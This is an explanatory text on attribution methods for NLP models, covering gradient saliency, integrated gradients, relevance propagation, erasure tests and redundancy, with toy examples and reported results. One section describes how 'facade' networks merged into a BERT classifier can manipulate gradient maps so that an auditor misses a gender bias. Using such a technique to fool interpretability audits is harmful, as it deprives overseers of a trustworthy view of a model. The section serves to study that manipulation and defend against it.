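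Control phrases test the interpretation. The random words in Li and colleagues' plot show where unrelated vocabulary falls, but they don't show what "not" does by itself. In scorer A, "not" lowers the score by 0.5 even when "good" is absent. If a real network does the same, "not bad" may lie near the negative words only because the network treats both of its words as negative. Plotting "not" with neutral adjectives, as in "not blue" or "not wooden", would show whether this is so. For the two-clause sentences, the control is to add a neutral clause such as "and I saw it on Tuesday" to both "I like the movie" and "I hate the movie". If even the neutral clause moves "I like the movie", but no addition moves "I hate the movie", the asymmetry has less to do with how the network weighs praise against criticism than the plot suggests.

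## Computing a saliency map from gradients

A saliency map colours each word by how strongly a chosen output responds to very small changes in the word's embedding. Gradients measure this response, so the map needs only differentiation, which deep-learning software already provides for training. A plot of activations or attention weights shows values inside the model, but not how the output depends on them.

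### From a class score to coloured words

The analyst first runs the model on the text and picks a class score, or the difference between two scores. A backward pass then gives the derivative of that quantity with respect to every coordinate of every token's embedding. For "I hate the movie.", which has five tokens including the full stop, 60-number embeddings give 300 derivatives. The analyst reduces each token's 60 derivatives to one number and colours the token by it. In their 2015 sentiment maps, Li and colleagues skipped the reduction and drew the whole grid, with one row per word and one cell per coordinate.

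The analyst has to turn off dropout, which disables units at random during training, or the map will change from one run to the next. If a word is repeated, the analyst also has to differentiate with respect to each occurrence, because the derivative for the word's entry in the embedding table is the sum of the derivatives for all its occurrences.

The justification is a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function by its tangent. Near the word's actual embedding e₀, the class score is approximately

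S(e) ≈ S(e₀) + w·(e − e₀), where w = ∂S/∂e at e₀

Collecting the constants gives S(e) ≈ w·e + b, with b = S(e₀) − w·e₀. This has the form of a linear classifier, with w as its weights. Li and colleagues therefore took the size of each weight as the saliency of that coordinate:

S(e) = |w(e)|

(They used S for both the class score and the saliency.) If a coordinate has a derivative of −0.8, raising it by 0.01 lowers the class score by about 0.008, and its saliency is 0.8.

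As noted earlier, the paper describes its plots as derivatives of the loss L instead. With two classes and the usual loss, the two are closely related:

∂L/∂e = −(1 − p) · ∂(s₁ − s₂)/∂e

Here p is the probability of the correct label, s₁ is its score and s₂ is the score of the other label. The factor 1 − p makes the maps pale when the model is confident. It is the same for every word, so within one sentence a loss map has the same relative colours as a map of the gap between the scores. With five classes, the loss mixes the gradients of all five scores, so the relative colours can change.

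### Reducing a word's gradient to one number

Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates and a word's gradient is (3, −4). The sum of the gradient's absolute values is 7, and its Euclidean length is 5. If the word's embedding is (1, 0.5), the signed product of gradient and embedding is 3 × 1 − 4 × 0.5 = 1.

The absolute sum and the length both discard the sign, so a word that counts against the label looks the same as one that supports it. They can also rank words differently. A word with 60 derivatives of 0.1 has a sum of 6 and a length of 0.77, while a word with a single nonzero derivative of 1 scores 1 on both measures. The sum also depends on the direction of the axes. Rotating the space so that (3, −4) becomes (5, 0) reduces the sum from 7 to 5 but leaves the length at 5. Length is the safer measure because a model's embedding axes usually have no special meaning.

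The signed product, or gradient times input, estimates how much the score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. For a linear model, it is the coefficient times the feature value. But positive and negative terms can cancel. With the embedding (4, 3), the word above would get 12 − 12 = 0, although the score is as sensitive to it as before. It is also easy to differentiate the loss instead of the score by mistake, which reverses the sign and swaps the map's colours.

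Some researchers take the absolute value of the product and divide it by the sentence's total, so the words' shares sum to one. This makes sentences of different lengths easier to compare, but it discards the sign and the overall scale. A sentence whose words all have little effect then looks as vivid as one in which a single word determines the outcome.

### "I hate the movie" on three networks

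Li and colleagues drew maps of three sentences for the simple recurrent network, the LSTM and the bidirectional LSTM. For "I hate the movie", all three maps highlighted "hate". The LSTM's map was more sharply focused than the recurrent network's, and the bidirectional LSTM's barely highlighted the other words. The researchers suggested that the gates filter out irrelevant material.

The second sentence was "I hate the movie that I saw last night". All three networks classified it correctly, and "hate" still stood out despite the seven or eight steps that followed. The recurrent network's map again gave too much weight to words unrelated to sentiment.

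For the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the recurrent network's map highlighted only the second clause, yet the network correctly labelled the sentence very negative. When Li and colleagues ran "though the plot is interesting" on its own, the network labelled it positive with high confidence. The first clause must therefore have determined the full sentence's label, which the map failed to show. The LSTM's map emphasised the first clause, and the bidirectional LSTM's map highlighted both "hate the movie" and "plot is interesting".

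The network's correct answer shows that it had not forgotten the first clause, even though the gradient there had vanished. Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives are only a rough approximation and may not suffice for highly non-linear models. The equation of the recurrent network suggests how the gradient can vanish while the information survives. The derivative for an early word contains a factor for each later step, and each factor includes the slope of tanh, which is 1 − h² for a unit with value h. If "hate" pushes a unit to 0.99, the unit holds a strong signal, but the slope is only 0.02, so a slight change to "hate" hardly moves it. The paper does not test whether this happened here.

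Using absolute values may have made the map more misleading. "Interesting" could be salient because it counts against "very negative", but a map without signs can't show this. The failure also weakens the comparison between the three networks. If a clause that is blank on the map can determine the label, the pale words in the LSTM's map of the second sentence may matter too, so the sharper maps are not necessarily more faithful, even though they are more plausible.

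### Distance from the average embedding

Li and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs no derivatives. It takes the average of all the embeddings in the sentence and scores each coordinate of each word by its squared deviation from that average:

(eᵢⱼ − ēⱼ)²

where eᵢⱼ is coordinate j of word i and ēⱼ is the sentence's average for that coordinate. The reasoning is that training moves the embeddings of informative words away from the rest, so that they still stand out after many layers of computation. On their example, the measure highlighted the sentiment words well.

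This measure works only when the model learns its embeddings from scratch for the task, because embeddings from another source may differ for reasons unrelated to sentiment. Li and colleagues also doubted how well it shows the way words combine. Their doubt is justified, because in a two-word phrase such as "not good" the average lies exactly halfway between the two embeddings, so both words always get the same score, whatever the network has learned. The measure also ignores word order, the class score and every layer above the embeddings, so it describes the vocabulary more than the model's decision.

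### Saturation in the toy scorers

The toy scorers introduced earlier show what a gradient misses. For scorer A, s = 2g − 0.5n − 3ng, the derivatives are

∂s/∂g = 2 − 3n and ∂s/∂n = −0.5 − 3g

At "not good", where both variables are 1, the gradient is −1 for "good" and −3.5 for "not". Both values are correct as slopes. While "not" is present, a small increase in "good" does lower the score. But the values are not shares of the score, because each derivative includes the whole interaction of −3. Adding them counts the interaction twice and gives −4.5, whereas the phrase scores −1.5.

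For scorer B, s = 2(a + b − ab), the derivatives are 2(1 − b) for "great" and 2(1 − a) for "wonderful". Both are zero when both words are present. The review's score of 2 comes entirely from these two words, yet a gradient map would be blank. Taking the absolute value of the gradient or multiplying it by the input still gives zero.

This is called saturation. The score has reached a plateau, where the gradient gives no information about the earlier rise. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates it with a function of one variable, x, that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the function equals 1. Scorer B reaches its plateau through redundancy, which is common in reviews because people who like a film tend to praise it more than once.

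### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the plateau by measuring slopes along the whole way up. They choose a baseline x′, an uninformative input, and move in a straight line from it to the real input x. At each point they compute the gradient, and they multiply its average by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the output to explain, i is one coordinate, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. For text, adding up the results for all the coordinates of a word's embedding gives each word one signed number.

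The empty text is the natural baseline for the toy scorers, and both variables equal α along the path. In scorer A, the slope for "good" is 2 − 3α, which averages 0.5, and the slope for "not" is −0.5 − 3α, which averages −2. In scorer B, both slopes are 2(1 − α), which averages 1.

| | Scorer A: "good" | Scorer A: "not" | Scorer B: "great" | Scorer B: "wonderful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the full text | −1 | −3.5 | 0 | 0 |
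| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Score of the full text | −1.5 | −1.5 | 2 | 2 |

The integrated gradients now add up to the score of each text. In general, they sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Completeness does not make this the only reasonable way to divide the score. In scorer A, the method splits the interaction of −3 equally between the two words, so "good" gets 2 − 1.5 and "not" gets −0.5 − 1.5. A reader who sees only the map can't tell that an interaction exists. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs.

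A program approximates the integral with an average over m points, which requires m gradient computations. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5 per cent of the correct value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. Completeness provides a check on the approximation, since scorer A's attributions should sum to −1.5. With ten steps and slopes computed at the end of each, the attributions are 0.35 and −2.15, which sum to −1.8. With 100 steps they are 0.485 and −2.015, which sum to −1.53. Computing each slope at the middle of its step removes the error here, because the slopes change at a constant rate.

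Sundararajan and colleagues used the method both to confirm expectations and to find faults. In a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for, "how many" counted as evidence for a numeric answer, as expected. But the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question, which suggests that the network had learned a coincidental pattern in its training data.

### The baseline and the path

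Every attribution from integrated gradients is relative to the baseline. If the baseline for scorer A is the word "good" instead of the empty text, only "not" changes along the path, so "not" receives the full difference of −3.5 and "good" receives 0. If the baseline is "not", "good" receives −1. In the same phrase, "good" can therefore receive 0.5, 0 or −1 depending on the baseline, and all three maps satisfy completeness.

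For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding as the baseline. No word has this embedding, so it isn't a valid input, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero stands for no importance at all. For translation, they kept the start and end markers and set only the other embeddings to zero. They also advise checking that the output at the baseline is close to zero. If the baseline scores 1.5 and the text scores 2, the map accounts for only the difference of 0.5.

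The straight line is also a choice, and other paths can give different attributions. Adding "good" first and "not" second gives 2 and −3.5, while the opposite order gives −1 and −0.5. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths keep completeness but may lose symmetry, the requirement that interchangeable inputs with equal values receive equal attributions. The 2017 paper presented the straight line as the only path that guarantees symmetry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the 2017 paper's uniqueness claims, and gives other sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies.

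Such axioms narrow the choice of method but don't determine how to divide credit fairly between inputs. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1. Averaging each input's contribution over the two orders in which they can be added gives each half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these results somewhat subjective.

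### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) replaces the derivatives of the backward pass with rules for dividing up the score. The output starts with a relevance equal to its score. Each unit then passes its relevance to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. For a linear layer, the usual rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢWᵢⱼ · Rⱼ / (zⱼ + ε)

where xᵢWᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j, zⱼ is the total that unit j received, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a unit received contributions of 4 and −1 and has a relevance of 6, it passes back 8 and −2. The total stays at 6, and this conservation from layer to layer plays the part that completeness plays in integrated gradients. A function with one input and one output, such as tanh, passes its relevance back unchanged, so a flat stretch doesn't block it.

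Transformers need further rules because they multiply activations by one another and normalise them. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) identified attention heads and layer normalisation, which rescales each vector, as the main reasons gradients are unreliable in these models. Its variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance only through the value vectors. It therefore assigns no relevance through the queries and keys that determined those weights.

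Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, added rules for these parts. When the model multiplies an attention weight by a value, each factor receives half of the product's relevance. Normalisation passes relevance back unchanged. For the softmax that produces the attention weights, the rule is

Rᵢ(in) = xᵢ · (Rᵢ(out) − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ(out))

where xᵢ is an input to the softmax and sᵢ the corresponding output. This step does not conserve relevance among the inputs. A softmax produces equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so Achtibat and colleagues assign part of the relevance to a constant term. Two older ways of forcing conservation made the relevances explode to around 10¹⁵ in one of their examples, and the resulting maps resembled random noise.

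### Reported accuracy and cost

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on the language model Llama 2 7B. They replaced token embeddings with zeros, once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means a better ranking. On Mixtral 8x7B and Flan-T5-XL, they checked how often the most relevant token lay inside the correct answer to a question about a passage.

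| Method | Llama 2, film reviews (area) | Llama 2, Wikipedia (area) | Mixtral, answer found | Flan-T5, answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP scored best or tied for best in every column. A method that combines attention maps with gradients equalled it on Flan-T5 and came close on Wikipedia, with 9.79. The comparison may be unfair to integrated gradients, which ran with only 20 steps, the fewest its inventors recommend. The last two columns measure plausibility more than faithfulness, because they rest on the assumption that the model used the words a person would point to.

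AttnLRP needs about as much computation as one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients needs a backward pass for each step. Removing tokens one at a time takes a forward pass per token but uses much less memory. On a machine with four 40-gigabyte graphics processors, Achtibat and colleagues could run this kind of removal method on a 70-billion-parameter model with 4,096 tokens of text, while LRP ran out of memory.

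The backward pass also assigns a relevance score to every hidden unit. The small model Phi-1.5 completed a prompt about where ice bears live with "Arctic", and one of the most relevant units responded to texts about cold. When researchers switched that unit off and strongly amplified one associated with sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. This confirms that the units can influence the output, but strong amplification might have had that effect even if the relevance scores were inaccurate.

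### Later work on relevance propagation

Sundararajan and colleagues objected in 2017 that LRP can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP's rule for products has this flaw. For example, suppose y = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so that y is 24. If the network first multiplies x₁ by x₂, the rule assigns 6 to each of them and 12 to x₃. If it first multiplies x₂ by x₃, the rule assigns 12 to x₁ and 6 to each of the others, even though the function is the same.

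You and colleagues also compared maps of the classifier BERT with the effect of masking one token at a time. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the average correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On longer film reviews, the figures were 0.26, 0.25 and 0.00. Although the simpler CP-LRP had the highest correlation on the Treebank, AttnLRP did slightly better there when the team removed tokens cumulatively. A low correlation does not prove a map wrong, because masking single tokens can also miss some effects, but it does mean the methods are not interchangeable.

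In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier versions of LRP ignored positional encodings, which give a transformer each token's position. When a model adds a position vector to the embedding, their method divides the relevance between the two. It takes about as much computation as AttnLRP, and they report better results. However, their final map sums only positive contributions, so it can't show evidence against the output.

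LRP has also become easier to apply. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) works on the computation graph that deep-learning software already builds, so each architecture doesn't need a new implementation. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses LRP to study failures of large language models on realistic benchmarks. It describes how a modified form of gradient times input yields the relevances in one backward pass. Tracing relevance between particular hidden states requires many more targets, which the method processes in batches.

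### Gradients that someone has manipulated

A model's developer can also make its gradients misleading on purpose. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, trained a small "facade" network to give every class nearly the same probability while having large gradients on chosen words. They added its outputs to those of a BERT classifier. The combined model predicted much as the original classifier did, but its gradients came mostly from the facade.

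A function can be nearly constant and still have steep slopes. For example, 0.001 · sin(10,000x) never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 10. Adding it to a class score would change almost no predictions but could dominate the score's gradient.

Wang and colleagues merged the two networks layer by layer into a model with the size and structure of an ordinary larger BERT. In one version, the facade shifted the gradient to the first word of the text. Accuracy on the Treebank was 92.7 per cent before the merger and 92.8 per cent after it. The merged and original models made the same predictions 99 per cent of the time for sentiment and 98 per cent of the time when judging whether one sentence follows from another.

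The maps changed completely. The table shows how often the first word received the highest attribution in the sentiment task. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several copies of the input with random noise added. For the last column, the team also fine-tuned the original classifier to have small gradients before merging it.

| Method | Original | Merged | Merged after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
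| Gradient times input | 8.3% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% | 47.8% |

Integrated gradients resisted the basic attack because it depends on how much the output changes between the baseline and the input, and the facade's output hardly changes. The fine-tuned version shows the limits of this protection. The attack also worked on an LSTM, where the first word's share of top places under gradient times input rose from 2 to 81 per cent.

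The researchers trained a classifier to tell surgeons' biographies from physicians', using data skewed to encourage gender bias. In the original model, gender pronouns received 15 per cent more gradient attribution than the average token. After the model was merged with a facade that shifted gradient attribution towards common function words, they received 56 per cent less. An auditor with only a gradient map would have seen little sign of the bias, but integrated gradients still revealed it.

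This threat matters most when an outsider audits a model whose developer has something to hide. Someone debugging a classifier they trained has no reason to expect a facade. Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that differ as much as possible, including some that rely only on the model's outputs. Fine-tuning a suspect model might remove the manipulation, but the auditor could not tell whether the map changed because the facade was gone or because fine-tuning had changed the classifier itself.

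## Erasing words, vector dimensions and hidden units

An erasure test removes part of the input, or part of a representation, and measures how the output changes, whereas a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to an embedding. The test needs only the model's outputs, so a facade network should have little influence on it.

An early erasure test, the omission score in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016), removes a word and measures how far the vector for the whole sentence moves. The researchers used a model that retrieves pictures to match captions. When they removed "baby" from one caption, the model retrieved a picture of a man lying on a bed. It is usually better to measure the change in the model's output, because the vector may move in ways that no later layer uses. Li and colleagues (2016) measured how the output changed when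 they erased words, single coordinates of word vectors and hidden units.

### The importance formula and its sign

The measure starts from the loss on the correct label c of an example e:

S(e, c) = −log P(c | e)

The analyst erases an item d, which can be a word, a coordinate or a unit, and computes the loss again. The importance of d is the relative change, averaged over a set of examples E:

I(d) = (1/|E|) · Σ [S(e, c) − S(e, c, ¬d)] / S(e, c)

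Here ¬d means "with d erased". For a word, E contains the test examples in which the word occurs.

Anyone who programs this formula as printed will get the opposite signs to those in the paper's tables. Erasing a useful word makes the correct label less likely, so the loss rises and the numerator is negative. The paper calls S the log-likelihood, but dropping the minus sign from its definition doesn't help, because the numerator and the denominator then both change sign. The tables nevertheless give useful words positive scores, such as 104 for "masterpiece". They fit the reversed formula, in which each example contributes

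S(e, c, ¬d) / S(e, c) − 1

With this sign, a score of 104 means the loss became 105 times as large. A loss cannot fall below zero, so no score can be lower than −1. The lowest score in the tables is −0.93, for "effective" in "effective but too-tepid biopic". All the scores below use the tables' sign.

### What the division does to the scores

When the model is confident, the original loss is close to zero, so dividing by it produces very large scores. The table compares the importance score with two simpler measures for four invented cases.

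| Probability of the correct label, before and after erasure | Fall in probability | Rise in loss | Importance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 → 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 0.60 → 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| 0.999 → 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 104 |
| 0.80 → 0.125 | 0.68 | 1.86 | 8.3 |

The last two rows show the highest scores Li and colleagues report for two of their sentiment networks: 104 for the bidirectional LSTM ("masterpiece") and 8.3 for the simple recurrent network ("pathetic"). They concluded that the bidirectional LSTM is more sensitive to removing sentiment words, presumably because its gates help it focus on them. But an erasure can score 104 even if the model still gives the right answer a probability of 90 per cent, while one that ruins the prediction can score only 8.3.

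The bidirectional LSTM was also the most accurate of the three networks, with 0.526 on the five-class task against 0.501 for the LSTM and 0.453 for the recurrent network. It was probably also more confident in the correct labels, which would make its scores higher even if each erasure raised the loss by the same amount. The paper doesn't report the probabilities, so these scores can't establish whether the networks really differ in sensitivity. Of ten sentiment words listed for all three networks, eight follow the overall order, but "hated" scores 4.3 for the recurrent network and 3.5 for the LSTM.

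Averaging makes the problem worse because the scores have a lower limit but no upper limit. A word could badly reduce the model's performance in 49 sentences, scoring near −1 in each, and still have a positive average if it scored 50 in one more.

The score also depends on how reliable the model's confidence is. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) cites evidence that neural networks' confidence far exceeds their accuracy, and proposes replacing confidence in leave-one-out tests with a measure based on similar training examples. Current language models can have even smaller losses. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026), four models had losses between 0.00009 and 0.0036 on the final answer, because their written reasoning had already stated it. With a loss of 0.00009, an erasure that lowered the answer's probability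 only to 0.99 would score about 111.

Recent work often leaves out the division. *AISA* (2026), a system for highway-construction safety, scores each word by how much erasing it lowers the probability of the predicted class. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) uses the fall in the log-probability of an AI agent's action, averaged over the tokens that describe the action. Both measures are easier to interpret, but the change in the gap between class scores is safer for comparing networks, for the reasons given earlier.

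Whatever the measure, a text of n tokens requires n extra runs, which take little compute for a film review but a lot for a long prompt. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove that one can estimate all n values with a number of runs that depends on the permitted error and not on n. The proof assumes that the model's response to removals is stable in a certain sense, and their experiments cover a small retrieval task.

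### Finding the words that mislead a model

Words with negative scores, such as "revelatory" in the earlier example, can reveal a model's errors. Li and colleagues ranked the words in the Treebank's test sentences by importance score and identified four patterns among the worst cases for the bidirectional LSTM.

| Pattern | Example | Score of the word |
|---|---|---|
| The word describes the film's content, not its quality | "evokes **shame** among all who are party to it" (positive) | −0.84 |
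| The context reverses the word's usual sentiment | "the smartest **bonehead** comedy of the summer" (very positive) | −0.82 |
| The sentence is hypothetical or ironic | "i should be **enjoying** this" (negative) | −0.81 |
| The sentence concedes a point before making the opposite one | "an intermittently **pleasing** but mostly routine effort" (negative) | −0.72 |

In all four, the network seems to have relied on a word's usual sentiment even though its sentiment in context was different. Some of the errors occur in all three networks. "Skip" in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" scores −0.83, −0.79 and −0.79, which suggests that the error comes more from how the word is used in the training data than from any one architecture.

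The ranking lists possible causes of error, and someone still has to check each case. A score of −0.90 means that the loss fell to a tenth of its original value. The probability of the correct label may have risen from 0.10 to 0.79, which probably corrects an error, or from 0.99 to 0.999, which changes nothing important. The tables show the correct label but not the predicted one, so a reader can't tell which happened. They also don't show how many of the model's errors each pattern explains.

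Some entries fit none of the four patterns. "Captivating" scores −0.76 in "a captivating cross-cultural comedy of manners", which annotators labelled "positive". The word probably pushes the network towards "very positive", another of the five classes, so removing it brings the prediction closer to the label even though the network correctly treats the word as praise. Other entries come from texts with almost nothing left after the erasure. One review, labelled neutral, consists of the single word "brimful" and a full stop. The recurrent network's score of −0.86 for that word shows only that it rates a lone full stop as more neutral than the whole review.

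Erasure identifies the word that misled the model but doesn't explain why it did. Meng, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Pair the Dots*, looked for the reason in the training data. They used gradients to find the word that most supported a wrong label. They then used influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if a training example had a different weight, to find the training sentences that most affected that word's saliency. One of their cases, which also appears in the 2016 tables, is a negative sentence that begins "the best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film", where "best" is the misleading word. The most influential training sentences included "another best of the year selection", in which "best" is real praise.

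The team then tried to correct such errors. For each misclassified sentence in a development set, they copied influential training examples, replaced words with synonyms or antonyms, added the copies to the training data and retrained the model. Adding four examples per error raised test accuracy by about one percentage point. When they added more, the model began to overfit the development set and accuracy dropped sharply.

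### Erasing a coordinate of the word vectors

To study single coordinates, Li and colleagues trained small networks on eight tasks, including tagging parts of speech, recognising names, and predicting a word's suffix, sentiment or frequency. The inputs were ready-made word vectors of 50 numbers each, from two widely used methods, word2vec and GloVe. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in every input, ran the trained network and computed the importance score. They plotted the scores as a heat map with one row per task and one column per coordinate.

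With word2vec, several coordinates stood out, and related tasks shared some of them. With GloVe, coordinate 31 dominated almost every task. When the researchers removed it and retrained the networks, coordinate 26 became dominant. Only after they removed both did importance spread across most of the others. The networks performed about as well without these coordinates:

| GloVe coordinates used in training | Parts of speech (accuracy) | Names (accuracy) | Sentiment (accuracy) | Word frequency (error) |
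|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.912 | 0.954 | 0.857 | 0.349 |
| Without 31 | 0.915 | 0.954 | 0.818 | 0.355 |
| Without 31 and 26 | 0.914 | 0.959 | 0.860 | 0.413 |

The dip in sentiment accuracy is probably noise. Its test set had only 446 words, so the dip amounts to 17 of them, and accuracy recovered when the second coordinate was also removed. The exception is frequency prediction, where the error rose by 18 per cent after both removals.

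That exception fits the researchers' explanation that both coordinates track how common a word is. Word frequency accounts for 55 per cent of the variance in the size of coordinate 31 and 27 per cent for coordinate 26. Frequency is useful for many language tasks, so the networks relied on these coordinates when they were available but had enough information elsewhere to work without them.

Coordinate 31 might also score so highly because its usual value is far from zero. UMass' *Word embedding demo* (2021) prints some 50-number GloVe vectors. For the common word "themselves", the 31st value is 3.05 and the 26th is −1.29, the two largest values in the vector by absolute size. For "ketchup", the 31st value is −0.23. Setting the coordinate to zero changes the vector for "themselves" about 13 times as much as the vector for "ketchup". An importance score depends on both how strongly the network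 responds to a coordinate and how far the coordinate's usual value is from zero, and the heat map doesn't show how much each contributes.

Erasing a coordinate from a trained network tests whether that network depends on it, while removing the coordinate and retraining tests whether the task requires it. In this experiment, the trained network depended on coordinate 31 but the task did not require it, so the heat map alone would have been a poor guide to which coordinates could be left out of the vectors.

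Modern language models have something similar called "outlier dimensions", which are coordinates of the last layer that have extreme values on at least half of all inputs. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues studied them in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) and found between 4 and 38 among the several thousand coordinates in each model. Setting them to zero reduced the accuracy of next-word prediction from 49.9 to 32.2 per cent in Qwen-14B and from 43.0 to 34.3 per cent in Pythia-12B. Erasing the same number of random coordinates, a control the 2016 study lacks, never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

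In most of these models, the outlier dimensions raise the scores of frequent words. Without them, Pythia predicted 11,116 distinct tokens over the whole test instead of 7,504. But extreme values are not a reliable sign of importance. OPT-13B has four outlier dimensions with the most extreme values of all, yet erasing them lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points, apparently because their contributions to the output cancel out.

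It is harder to establish that the link with frequency is causal. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) found that outliers in the hidden layers correlate with how often the input tokens occur in the training text. Changing how the text was split into tokens made removing outliers less harmful, but this might be because the change also produced a worse model. In that study, BERT tended to predict more frequent words once the outliers were removed, the opposite of what Macocco and colleagues saw. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the type of model and the definition of an outlier may account for the difference.

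### Erasing hidden units

Li and colleagues applied the same test to the hidden units of their tagging networks. A few coordinates in the input layer had high scores, while scores in higher layers were lower and more even. The researchers concluded that the final decision is more robust to a change in any one unit.

This is a reasonable conclusion about single units, but it does not mean that the higher layers matter less, since everything the classifier receives passes through them. The information may be spread over many units, so that the others can largely replace any one that is erased.

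In large language models, the rest of the network also responds to an erasure. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another layer increased its effect. In the middle layers, where this was strongest, such adjustments restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Because of this self-repair, an erasure test can greatly underestimate what a component contributes in the intact model. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) raises the question of what the "true effect" of a fully repaired component would be. It adds that the problem is smaller when the aim is only to find the important components. Repair is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest, so these still stand out, but borderline components may be misclassified.

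Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that a model does not repair itself after an ablation. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true or false. They replaced a neuron's activation with its value on the opposite statement and measured the gap between the scores for the right and wrong answers. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect. Other units counteracted these core neurons even in the intact model, and did so less as the core signal weakened.

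Suppose a core neuron adds 4 to the gap and an opposing unit subtracts 1 in response. Erasing the neuron removes both effects, so the gap falls by 3. The opposing unit has only stopped subtracting, but an observer might think it compensated for the erasure.

Ahmad and colleagues support this account by varying the core signal in steps. If r is another unit and λ is the strength of the signal (1 in the intact model, 0 with the signal removed, −1 with it reversed), the contribution of r was close to a straight line:

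E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core neuron, and γ is negative for a unit that opposes the core neuron. A backup that switches on only after damage would give a flat line followed by a bend. Of 81 units and other directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the core. The researchers chose all 81 for their connection with words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for units in general. The relationship is a straight line only within the signal's normal range.

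These results don't contradict the even spread of importance in the 2016 networks, which were tiny and had a different task, but they show that one can't assume such a spread in a large model. A heat map of single-unit erasures also shows the net effect of each unit and everything that responds to it, which may be much smaller than the unit's own contribution.

### Redundancy

The toy scorers show how incomplete a leave-one-out score can be. Here, a word's importance is the score of the full text minus the score without that word. Scorer A gives "not good" a score of −1.5. Removing "good" leaves a score of −0.5, so the importance of "good" is −1. Removing "not" leaves a score of 2, so the importance of "not" is −3.5.

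Scorer B gives a review containing "great" and "wonderful" a score of 2. Erasing either word alone leaves the score at 2, so each word receives an importance of 0. Erasing both lowers the score by 2.

The single erasures give exactly the same values as the gradient in the previous section, so a leave-one-out map would have the same faults. The methods agree here because each toy score changes at a constant rate as a single word fades out, so the slope equals the full change. In real networks the rate can vary, so the two methods can differ. Running "though the plot is interesting" on its own in the 2015 study in effect erased the first clause and revealed an influence that the gradient map had missed, but both methods fail when words are redundant.

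Redundancy is easy to find in practice. *Double Trouble* (2021) shows a classifier's results for "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age." The label stays positive with a confidence of 1.0 whichever single word is removed, though rounding may hide some change that the class scores would show. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) removed single steps from the written reasoning of language models. At most 8.9 per cent of the steps were critical in any combination of model and test, so more than 90 per cent were individually dispensable. Those steps could not necessarily all be deleted together, because two steps that state the same intermediate result are each dispensable only while the other remains.

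A low score therefore means that the output doesn't depend on a part while the other parts are in place. The part may still contain the relevant information, as coordinate 26 did before it became dominant. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) classed 85 per cent of the neurons in BERT and a similar model, XLNet, as redundant. They kept 97 per cent of the performance on downstream tasks using at most 10 per cent of the neurons. Most of the neurons they left out were duplicates of a kind, so they still held information.

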